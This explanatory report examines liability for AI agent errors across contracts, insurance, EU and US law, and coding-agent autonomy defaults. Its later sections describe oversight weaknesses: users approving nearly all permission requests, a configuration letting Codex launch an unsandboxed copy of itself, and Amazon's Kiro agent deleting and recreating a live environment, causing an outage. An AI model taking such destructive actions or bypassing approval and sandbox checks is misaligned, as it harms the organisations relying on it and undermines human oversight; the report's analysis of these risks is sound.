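Lawyers who advise buyers recommend asking vendors to accept more liability. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) suggests capping liability at a multiple of the fees that depends on how sensitive the data are and how foreseeable the harm is. It also describes "supercaps", higher limits for particular kinds of harm such as data breaches. A supercap for data breaches would not apply to wrong refunds, so a buyer of agents would need one that names the agent's own errors. The article also suggests asking for an indemnity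 against inaccurate outputs. According to the article, some vendors will probably refuse, but a refusal can lead to a useful negotiation about human review.

TermScout's *The New Due Diligence* recommends a cap of two to three times annual fees for a $500,000 contract and three to five times for contracts of $5 million or more, though these caps may differ from what buyers get. The example's cap of three times fees is at the top of the range for a $500,000 contract, which is twice the size of the city's. Clifford Chance thinks better terms may be possible for expensive or custom-built agents, but perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools.

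### Insurance exclusions and new cover for agents

The city could insure the $600,000 that the one-year cap leaves it to pay. The city's expected loss is $30,000 a year, and an insurer would charge more than that to cover its own costs and profit. An insurer that paid out and then pursued the vendor would normally have only the city's rights, so the cap would limit its claim too.

Some buyers may already have cover without knowing it, because older policies did not mention AI and so did not exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and some have begun to remove it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that the broadest excludes bodily injury, property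 damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and completed work.

Verisk defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model would almost certainly fit this definition. A speaker quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warned that wording in recent filings could exclude "any loss where AI played a role".

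These exclusions would hardly affect the refund case, because general liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses. They could matter a great deal to the housing department in the boiler case. If a tenant fell ill in an unheated flat after an agent cancelled the repair, the department would claim on its general liability policy, and an AI exclusion might leave it to pay the tenant itself.

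Berkley, another insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for policies that include errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. A vendor might rely on such a policy to pay the city. National Law Review advises buyers to require vendors to carry this insurance, but it protects the city only if the policy has no such exclusion. The city should therefore ask to see the policy's exclusions as well as the insurance certificate.

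Nobody seems to know how many policies exclude AI. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would cover AI for a higher premium instead. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that by November Erin Kenneally was arguing that insurers were excluding AI faster than they were adding cover for it. Kenneally's company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, so it benefits if businesses worry about gaps in their cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are adding explicit cover for AI.

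Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to interviews with industry executives and analysts in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually require a security event, such as a hack. The refund agent had permission to make payments, and nobody hacked it. When an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat it as a "non-cyber event". The city's loss could then fall outside both its general liability policy and its cyber policy.

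Some new insurance products are designed to address this gap. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that it covers the business's own losses and claims by third parties. It applies when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output, among other triggers. The inaccurate-output trigger might cover wrong refunds, though a city could not buy this policy. The scope and approval triggers work only if the business has decided what the agent may do and which actions need approval. A business that never wrote those limits down could struggle to prove that its agent had exceeded them.

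Insurers have few past claims on which to base prices, according to Claims Journal. They also face the same problem as a city that pays for a fix, because they can reward a careful vendor or buyer with a lower premium only if they can observe that care. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, proposes to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor had raised $10 million by October 2026. An insurer that pays for an agent's errors has good reason to block them, but it may also block useful actions, since it bears the cost of a wrong refund but not of a delayed one.

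### Buying a result instead of software

A buyer can also avoid some of these problems by changing what it buys. *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm Faegre Drinker, compares buying agents to outsourcing. A company that outsources its payroll expects the contractor to answer for its own staff's mistakes. If the company buys a payroll agent instead, it often gets a standard SaaS contract, which promises that the software will be available but not that it will pay people correctly.

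The firm proposes that the vendor run the agent itself and sell the finished work. The city would pay for correctly processed refunds, and the vendor would license, set up and maintain the agent. The vendor would tell the city where it uses agents and get approval for each function. The contract would also set measurable standards for quality and speed, with remedies if the vendor missed them.

Suppose the vendor promises that no more than 1% of refunds will be wrong. If the agent issues 50,000 refunds in a year and 4,000 are wrong, the error rate is 8% and the vendor has clearly broken its promise. To prove the breach, the city no longer has to find a sentence in the documentation that the agent contradicted. The vendor also has a reason to make the $20,000 fix if missing the target would cost it more.

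The cap still applies when the vendor promises a result. If it is one year's fees, the city would bear $600,000 of the loss. Service contracts often compensate the customer with credits against future bills, and a 10% credit here would be worth only $24,000. The city therefore has to negotiate the remedy as well as the error rate, and it needs records good enough to count the errors.

The vendor takes on more risk under this arrangement because it promises the city a result, while the developer that sold it the model may promise nothing about accuracy. The vendor has to bear that risk itself, insure against it or charge the city for it, and some vendors will refuse the arrangement. For those cases, Faegre Drinker suggests keeping the SaaS contract but adding targets for accuracy and turnaround time. If the parties cannot agree on targets, they could link payment to the savings the agent produces,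 after deducting the cost of the time the buyer's staff spend checking its work. The firm concedes that this would not resolve concerns about accuracy. An agent could save the city money in most years and still send out 4,000 wrong refunds in one of them.

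## Laws that override what the contract says

A contract generally binds only the parties who made it. So if the agent cancels a boiler repair and a tenant falls ill, the vendor cannot defend itself against the tenant with a disclaimer that only the housing department accepted. But the tenant still needs a law that gives them a claim. Courts once turned away injured people who had no contract with the manufacturer. New York's highest court abandoned that approach in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), holding a carmaker liable for negligence to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. Many legal systems have similar rules, but they mostly cover physical harm, and someone outside the contract who has only lost money usually has a much weaker claim.

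The tenant's claim against the department is simpler. In England, for example, the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 makes landlords responsible for keeping the heating in repair under most short leases, and the tenancy agreement generally can't exclude that duty. Once the tenant has reported the fault, the department has to compensate them whether a caseworker or an agent loses the report. The vendor's terms then limit how much of that compensation the department can recover from the vendor.

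Contract terms between two organisations are usually enforceable, but English law allows some challenges. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, no term can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and a buyer that accepted a vendor's written standard terms can ask a court to strike down a liability cap as unreasonable. These protections help only if English law governs the contract, and a large buyer with lawyers and a choice of vendors will find it harder to persuade the court that a cap is unreasonable.

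### Defective software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives people injured by defective software a direct claim against its manufacturer, without having to prove negligence. Software is a product under the directive even if customers only rent it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If the underlying model caused the defect, its developer is probably liable too, as the manufacturer of a component, and the tenant could claim the full amount from either firm. If the vendor is outside the EU, the tenant can also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

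A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The vendor could not avoid liability by warning that the agent makes mistakes, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. It also could not rely on the fact that nobody programmed the agent to cancel urgent repairs, because a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. The vendor's best reply is probably that a wrongly cancelled repair shows poor performance rather than a lack of safety, a distinction the directive draws. The tenant would have to argue that people are entitled to expect more from software that affects whether a home has heating.

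Proving any of this would be difficult for someone who has never seen the agent, so the directive makes it easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, including a rule that requires logging functions. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

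The disclosure rule applies only to the parties to a case, which is a weakness when the case involves an agent. If the tenant sues only the vendor but the log of the agent's actions is on the department's computers, national law determines whether the tenant can get it.

The directive also prevents a vendor from using a verification duty against the tenant. No contract term or national law may limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the vendor owes. Even if the department had promised to review every cancellation and reviewed none, the vendor would still owe the tenant full compensation and could only try to recover a share from the department afterwards.

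Most losses that buyers suffer are outside the directive, which compensates only natural persons. People can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data. Property used only for work is excluded, as are data used for work at all. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. A city whose agent pays out wrong refunds therefore can't claim under the directive, nor can a company whose agent deletes its customer database. Both have to rely on the contract and whatever general law allows.

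A buyer could also become a defendant under these rules. The directive treats anyone who puts their own name on a product as its manufacturer, so a department that presented a vendor's agent to tenants as its own software might count as one. A buyer also counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. But a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification arrives as an update. An update that let a question-answering tool cancel repairs might well count as substantial if it created a risk the manufacturer had not originally assessed.

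The date is also the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so if a country missed the deadline, the tenant's lawyer would have to argue from the older national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

### Orders that an agent places

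An agent can also cost a buyer money by agreeing to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, covers such agreements, and 49 US states have enacted it, according to Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what the software did. The official commentary treats such software as a tool, so its acts count as those of whoever uses it.

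Suppose an American housing department's agent orders 40 boilers from a supplier's website instead of four. The supplier can hold the department to the order. The department might plead mistake, but under the rule Stern and Greenwood describe, it would have to show that it did not bear the risk of the mistake. It would also have to show either that the supplier knew or should have known about the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A supplier might notice that 40 boilers is too many for a department that manages a few dozen flats, but it probably wouldn't question an order for six. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether people who use agents bear the risk simply because everyone knows that agents sometimes ignore instructions.

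Under section 10(2) of UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the transaction, whatever the contract says, if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it.

Stern and Greenwood read the rule as letting customers reverse purchases that their own shopping agent gets wrong, whatever the provider's disclaimers say. The statute's wording is less favourable, because it refers to an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's agent. That fits someone who types 40 instead of four into a seller's ordering bot, but it fits much less well when the person gave correct instructions and their own agent misread them. The housing department cannot use the rule in either case because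 it is not an individual. If it runs an agent that takes payments from tenants, it is more likely to have the rule used against it.

Companies and public bodies both have a practical reason to add a confirmation step: it gives the other person a chance to correct an error, and it may catch the department's own errors before they become binding orders. If an erroneous order does become binding, the department owes the supplier the full price and can recover from the vendor only what the vendor's terms allow.

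### Blaming the software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether Air Canada was responsible for what its website's chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

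Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea because the chatbot is part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything there. Air Canada also invoked its standard conditions but did not supply the relevant part. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

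Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. A buyer therefore cannot easily pass its duty to verify an agent's output on to its customers. The decision binds no other court, and it concerned a false statement rather than an action. But if an agent issued an invalid refund or cancelled a valid ticket, that action would look even more like the airline's own conduct.

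California has ruled out a related defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. Because "used" covers buyers, the housing department could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agent alone had decided to cancel the repair. Connecticut has a narrower rule that bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims from October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

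Under AB 316, the claimant must still prove negligence or some other legal wrong, and defendants can dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of others. A vendor can argue that the buyer gave the agent too much access, and the buyer can argue that the vendor shipped it with unsafe settings. If both are at fault, California's joint liability rules allow an injured claimant to collect all of their economic losses from either one. The tenant can identify the department more easily than an unfamiliar software company.

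### English law and the buyer in the middle

Legal scholars often conclude that developers and deployers should not be liable in tort for harm caused by AI agents, according to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is backed by the Ministry of Justice, is more confident in existing law. Its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, final text July 2026) concludes that English courts can apply ordinary contract and negligence law to AI, but accepts that judges may need to develop negligence law further for highly autonomous systems.

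The statement is not binding, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out, but judges will probably consult it because few cases about AI have reached the courts. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* says the statement excludes data protection and issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. A city should therefore be careful about applying all of it to itself.

The taskforce expects liability for negligence to depend on how closely a firm is connected to the particular use. A firm that builds a tool for one purpose, such as reading medical scans, may owe the patient a duty of care if it should have known that the tool makes harmful errors that radiologists struggle to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not have foreseen. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the firms between the developer and the injured person the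 "squeezed middle". They are more exposed to claims and may be unable to get matching protection from their own suppliers.

Some buyers can be liable even when they have done nothing wrong. An employer can be vicariously liable for a careless employee, but not for an AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce's final statement adds another basis for liability. Certain organisations owe duties they cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. In the taskforce's example, an NHS Trust uses another company's diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The Trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

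If a company is sued and has not kept evidence of what its AI did, a court may also draw conclusions against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. This gives the buyer a reason to keep logs whatever the contract says.

A disclaimer can help a company against claims by outsiders if they see it in time. The taskforce thinks a court is less likely to treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own if the company clearly labels it as AI-generated and unreviewed. Such a label affects how far a reader can reasonably rely on an answer. It would do little against a claim by a tenant whose repair an agent had already cancelled, because the tenant did not rely on any statement.

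Britain also lacks a rule like the EU's for software. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI built into a physical product but probably not AI sold purely as software, though the Law Commission has announced a review. After 9 December, a tenant injured through the same cloud-based agent could claim against the vendor without proving fault in an EU country that has adopted the new rules, but in England would probably need to prove negligence.

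### A claim that went straight to the vendor

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court for the Northern District of California, job applicants sued Workday, which sells software that helps companies sort applications, instead of the employers that rejected them. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who reports having anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools screened out applicants because of race, age and disability.

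Federal discrimination law mainly covers employers and those who act for them. In an early ruling, the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be its customers' legal agent because they had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's software had automated. Vendors' standard terms treat an AI agent's actions as the customer's own use of a tool. But under the court's reasoning, the more a customer delegates to the tool, the easier it becomes to sue the vendor.

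On 22 June 2026 the court went further under California's own discrimination law, rejecting Workday's argument that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. The judge held that a business acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. A contract that made customers responsible for all hiring decisions would not change that. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a separate ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

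These rulings let the claims go ahead but do not decide whether Workday discriminated against anyone. The court has preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a group action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse to certify wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday as calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues that each customer switches on and configures the features. Mills reports that the hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027.

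The case shows that a contract can complicate the search for evidence. Workday's subscription agreement allows it to hand over a customer's data under a court order, but in May 2026 a judge held that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge also held that Workday could withhold the results of its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. An employer sued over the same tools might also be unable to obtain those results.

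### Roles a contract cannot reassign

Data-protection law assigns duties according to what an organisation does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK version, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The housing department decides to use tenants' details to manage repairs, so it is the controller, even if its contract calls the vendor the controller.

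Under the same rule, if the vendor used tenants' repair requests to train a model for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use, even if the contract called it a processor. The EU AI Act similarly gives a provider's duties to a firm that rebrands or substantially modifies someone else's system, as Okoro and Radeljić (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applied this approach to agents in a January 2026 report, which explores future developments and is not formal guidance. The regulator says organisations remain responsible for ensuring that the agents they develop, deploy or integrate comply with data-protection law. It acknowledges that an agent's supply chain can make it harder to work out who is a controller and who is a processor.

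If the agent sends one tenant's medical details to another while arranging a repair, the first tenant can claim compensation from the department, which must pay unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The vendor, as a processor, is liable only if it broke a duty that the law places on processors or departed from the department's instructions. If both are liable, the tenant can claim the whole amount from either. If the agent misunderstood a vague instruction, the department may be the only party the tenant can successfully sue.

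### Getting the money back

A buyer that has compensated an outsider may have a legal right, beyond any in the contract, to recover some of the money from the vendor. The GDPR lets a controller that has paid full compensation reclaim the share for which others were responsible. In England, the NHS Trust in the taskforce's example could use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the developer was itself liable to the patient. The Act preserves contract terms that restrict such claims, so a well-drafted liability cap would probably still apply.

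In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, gives an employer no right to make another party share the cost of its liability. An employer that lost a Title VII case over a screening tool would therefore depend largely on its contract with the vendor to recover any of that money.

Suppose a court in an EU country orders the department to pay the sick tenant €90,000. The vendor was entirely at fault, but the contract caps the vendor's total liability at the annual fee of €60,000. The department recovers at most €60,000, so it must cover at least €30,000 itself. If the same fault makes a second tenant ill, the first claim may already have used up the cap, and the department would then have to pay the second tenant entirely from its own budget.

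The new EU directive may offer a way around the cap. It lets someone who has taken over the injured person's rights, by law or contract, bring a claim. If the department paid the tenant and took over the tenant's claim, it could try to sue the vendor for the full €90,000, as the tenant could have done. The vendor would argue that the department had agreed to the cap for every kind of claim, and that the ban on such limits protects only the injured person. Because the new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, no court has yet decided between these arguments.

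## How default autonomy settings shift responsibility

If the dispute over the cancelled boiler repair went to court, the vendor would probably argue that the housing department had let the agent cancel requests without approval. The department might reply that the agent came set up that way. The court would then need to know the product's default autonomy setting and whether anyone had changed it. The best public evidence about such settings comes from vendors of coding agents, who document the settings in detail.

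### What the settings control

Vendors often provide separate settings for what an agent can access and when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, calls these the sandbox mode and the approval policy. The sandbox is a technical barrier that confines the agent to certain files and can cut it off from the internet. A user can turn off approval requests so that the agent works without interruption. This is much less risky if the sandbox stays on, because the agent then cannot change anything outside its folder.

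The vendor chooses the built-in default, an administrator can replace it for the whole organisation, and users can adjust it within the administrator's limits. In Claude Code, users switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, but an administrator can disable the most permissive modes for everyone, as Anthropic explains in its settings documentation. The vendor also keeps some control after the sale. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the company can turn off Claude Code's automatic mode from its own servers, and new sessions then start in a mode that prompts the user.

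An agent also needs credentials, such as passwords, keys or roles, to get into other systems. If it uses an employee's login, it can normally do whatever that employee can, even if the task requires far less. OpenAI removes stored secrets from Codex's cloud environment before the agent starts work. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read a project's credentials file and send the credentials to the services they belong to.

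Settings also affect what evidence is kept. Codex can export a log showing whether a user or the configuration approved each action. A court could use that log to answer much of its question, but the export is off by default.

### Defaults in late 2026

Claude Code used to ask users before running commands or changing files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Automated runs, which have nobody to ask, still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

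In auto mode a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Most edits in the project's own folder skip this review. By default the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending sensitive data outside. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to release anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces these limits, but they can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

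According to the June 2026 version of its documentation, Codex can read and edit files and run commands in its workspace, but it still asks the user before using the internet or editing files elsewhere. The user can send these requests to a second model instead. In the ChatGPT desktop app, neither that option nor full access appears in the menu until someone enables it, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of a newer guide to permissions.

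Snowflake's Cortex Code, which works on a company's data as well as its code, lets users choose in each chat between default approvals and a bypass that also covers database commands. Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns that the agent "can still make destructive changes; you just won't be asked first".

A Claude Code customer who never changed a setting could therefore have had a person approving commands in July and a model approving them in December. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for the agent's actions in both cases.

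### Which checks the software enforces

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared settings like these with vendors' terms for four coding agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They followed Treude's suggestion to tie responsibility to particular events. They archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, as they stood on 16 August 2026. These included documentation for the agents and for GitHub's controls on changes to code, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

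The study follows a change to a program through nine events. Someone assigns the task, and the agent plans it, writes the code and opens a pull request (a proposal to add the change to the shared code). After automated checks run, someone reviews the proposal, approves it, merges it into the main version and deploys it for people to use. For each event, Farrag and Saber recorded who may act, who acted and under what identity, who must check the work, whom the terms hold responsible, and what record remains.

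Checks are classified by whether the software refuses to continue until the check happens and whether a person performs it. The table gives an example of each combination. A Cursor feature that approves pull requests did not fit the original single scale of enforced, advised or absent, because the software enforced the check but an AI agent carried it out.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
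|---|---|---|
| Work stops until the check happens | A colleague approves the pull request, if the team has made this a requirement | Cursor's agent approves changes below a set level of risk |
| Work can continue without the check | The documentation advises people to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot looks for errors in every pull request |

A default setting can require a person's approval without ensuring that the person reviews the work carefully. GitHub, by default, does not run automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone with the right permissions clicks a button, but that person can click it without reading the code.

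Farrag and Saber found 18 mechanisms for checking an agent's work, 15 of which require a check. Vendors state the default for only six of the 15. Farrag and Saber inferred that the other nine were off by default, or applied only in a mode users had to select, because the documentation gave instructions for turning them on. A buyer who reads the documentation often cannot tell which safeguards will be on when the product arrives. Vendors describe 13 of the 15 as mechanisms that customers can turn on or off or may be allowed to bypass. The total would be 11 without four mechanisms that work only in a particular mode, which the researchers included under a rule they wrote down after the coding.

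An independent coder reclassified 13 of the mechanisms without seeing the original labels and agreed with 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that reaches 1 when coders always agree, was 0.81 for whether a check is compelled and 0.75 for who performs it. With so few items, the margins of error are wide. Both disagreements concerned GitHub's rule that Copilot's agent cannot merge its own pull request, which the independent coder could not find in the archive because the page had failed to download. Nobody coded the defaults a second time.

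The study's claims about what the documentation lacks were less reliable. The first round of coding produced eight such claims, and later readers refuted five. One was that Claude Code had no gate on merging, but another reader found a page explaining that auto mode blocks merging changes that no person has approved.

Farrag and Saber's main finding is also a claim that something is missing. The terms require users to check the agent's work, but the researchers found no record in any of the documentation that would show whether anyone had. GitHub's audit log records that a person submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it, and it keeps the entry for 180 days. Five of the eight earlier claims were wrong, so someone may yet find a record that the study missed, although the researchers read the relevant pages in full and a second reader rechecked the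 agents' documentation.

Data from real projects are consistent with the finding. Farrag and Saber cite work by Peralta and colleagues, who manually inspected 717 pull requests from coding agents. Of those that people merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Someone may still have read the code in that 5.5%, but the records don't show whether anyone did. Even before AI agents, an approval didn't show how carefully a person had read the code.

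### Cursor's and GitHub's terms beside their products

Suppose the housing department's programmers use Cursor to maintain the repairs system. Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms makes the programmers responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions and for all the risks of using them. This is the familiar duty to verify, as long as a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it.

If a programmer turns on automatic execution, which runs suggested code without manual review, clause 1.7 also applies. Under that clause, anyone who enables the feature assumes all the risks, including outages and lost data, and is solely responsible for having safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. The programmer can no longer evaluate each suggestion before it runs, so the department has to build a safe system around the agent instead.

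No clause specifically covers Cursor's feature for approving pull requests. The feature scores the risk of each change and can approve those below a threshold the customer sets. It withholds approval if Cursor's AI reviewers report problems that need a person's attention, and Cursor warns in its documentation that the feature does not replace a full code review. Clause 1.7 probably does not apply, because approving a change is not the same as executing code. Clause 1.4 still applies, so the programmers are responsible for an evaluation that Cursor's own agent performed.

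Farrag and Saber see no contradiction in that, since people can delegate a task and remain responsible for it. They object that the record of an approval does not show whether the judgement was an agent's or a person's. GitHub's log can mark an AI agent's actions, but Cursor's automations may run under a user's own login, and the archive contains no statement that GitHub would mark those actions. If an approved change made the repairs system drop urgent requests, the department might be unable to show whether any programmer had looked at the change.

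GitHub's product is stricter than Cursor's, but its terms fit the product less well. Copilot's cloud agent writes code and opens pull requests but cannot approve or merge them. The person who assigned the task cannot approve them either, so a team that requires approval needs a second person. The AI section of GitHub's terms for individual users does not mention agents. It makes the user responsible for reviewing, testing and validating "output" before use, wording that suits a product that only returns text.

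The AI terms for large customers mention agents, but only those that the customer builds or installs from a template. In three documents that apply to these customers, Farrag and Saber found no express duty to check output. A city may still have that duty, because general law may impose it, and so might the Microsoft terms that GitHub's terms refer to, which the researchers had not collected. Anthropic's terms state such a duty for both consumers and businesses, so its absence from the three documents is not simply a result of how companies write business contracts.

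Users and administrators can also get around GitHub's strict default. Users of the Copilot app can enable "agent merge", which has an agent fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could authorise Copilot's code reviewer to approve changes, an option that is off by default. An administrator who turned it on could replace a person's approval with software's without changing the contract.

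### How people respond to approval requests

An approval step protects the buyer only if people pay attention to it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they review some decisions more closely than others.

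Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work. Partway through each session, an approval request for a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of a normal one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so a person working alongside it would have added very little.

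The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic published the results to justify its new default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. It also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose different modes may be doing different work.

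Research on pensions and other everyday choices has long found that many people keep whatever option they are given. Users of coding agents do this too, but less as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study that measured this change in Claude Code when the default was manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for newer users, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Some may have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble.

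By the summer of 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used its bypass mode or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority had let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which covers nearly any program someone might write. One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

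Because of these habits, a strict default can leave a buyer worse off than a looser one if it annoys people into removing every check. The figures don't show how often that happens, because nobody gave similar users different defaults and compared the harm.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption (The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*). A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that at least two such outages had occurred, both "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervention (OODA Loop's *Multiple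 AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*).

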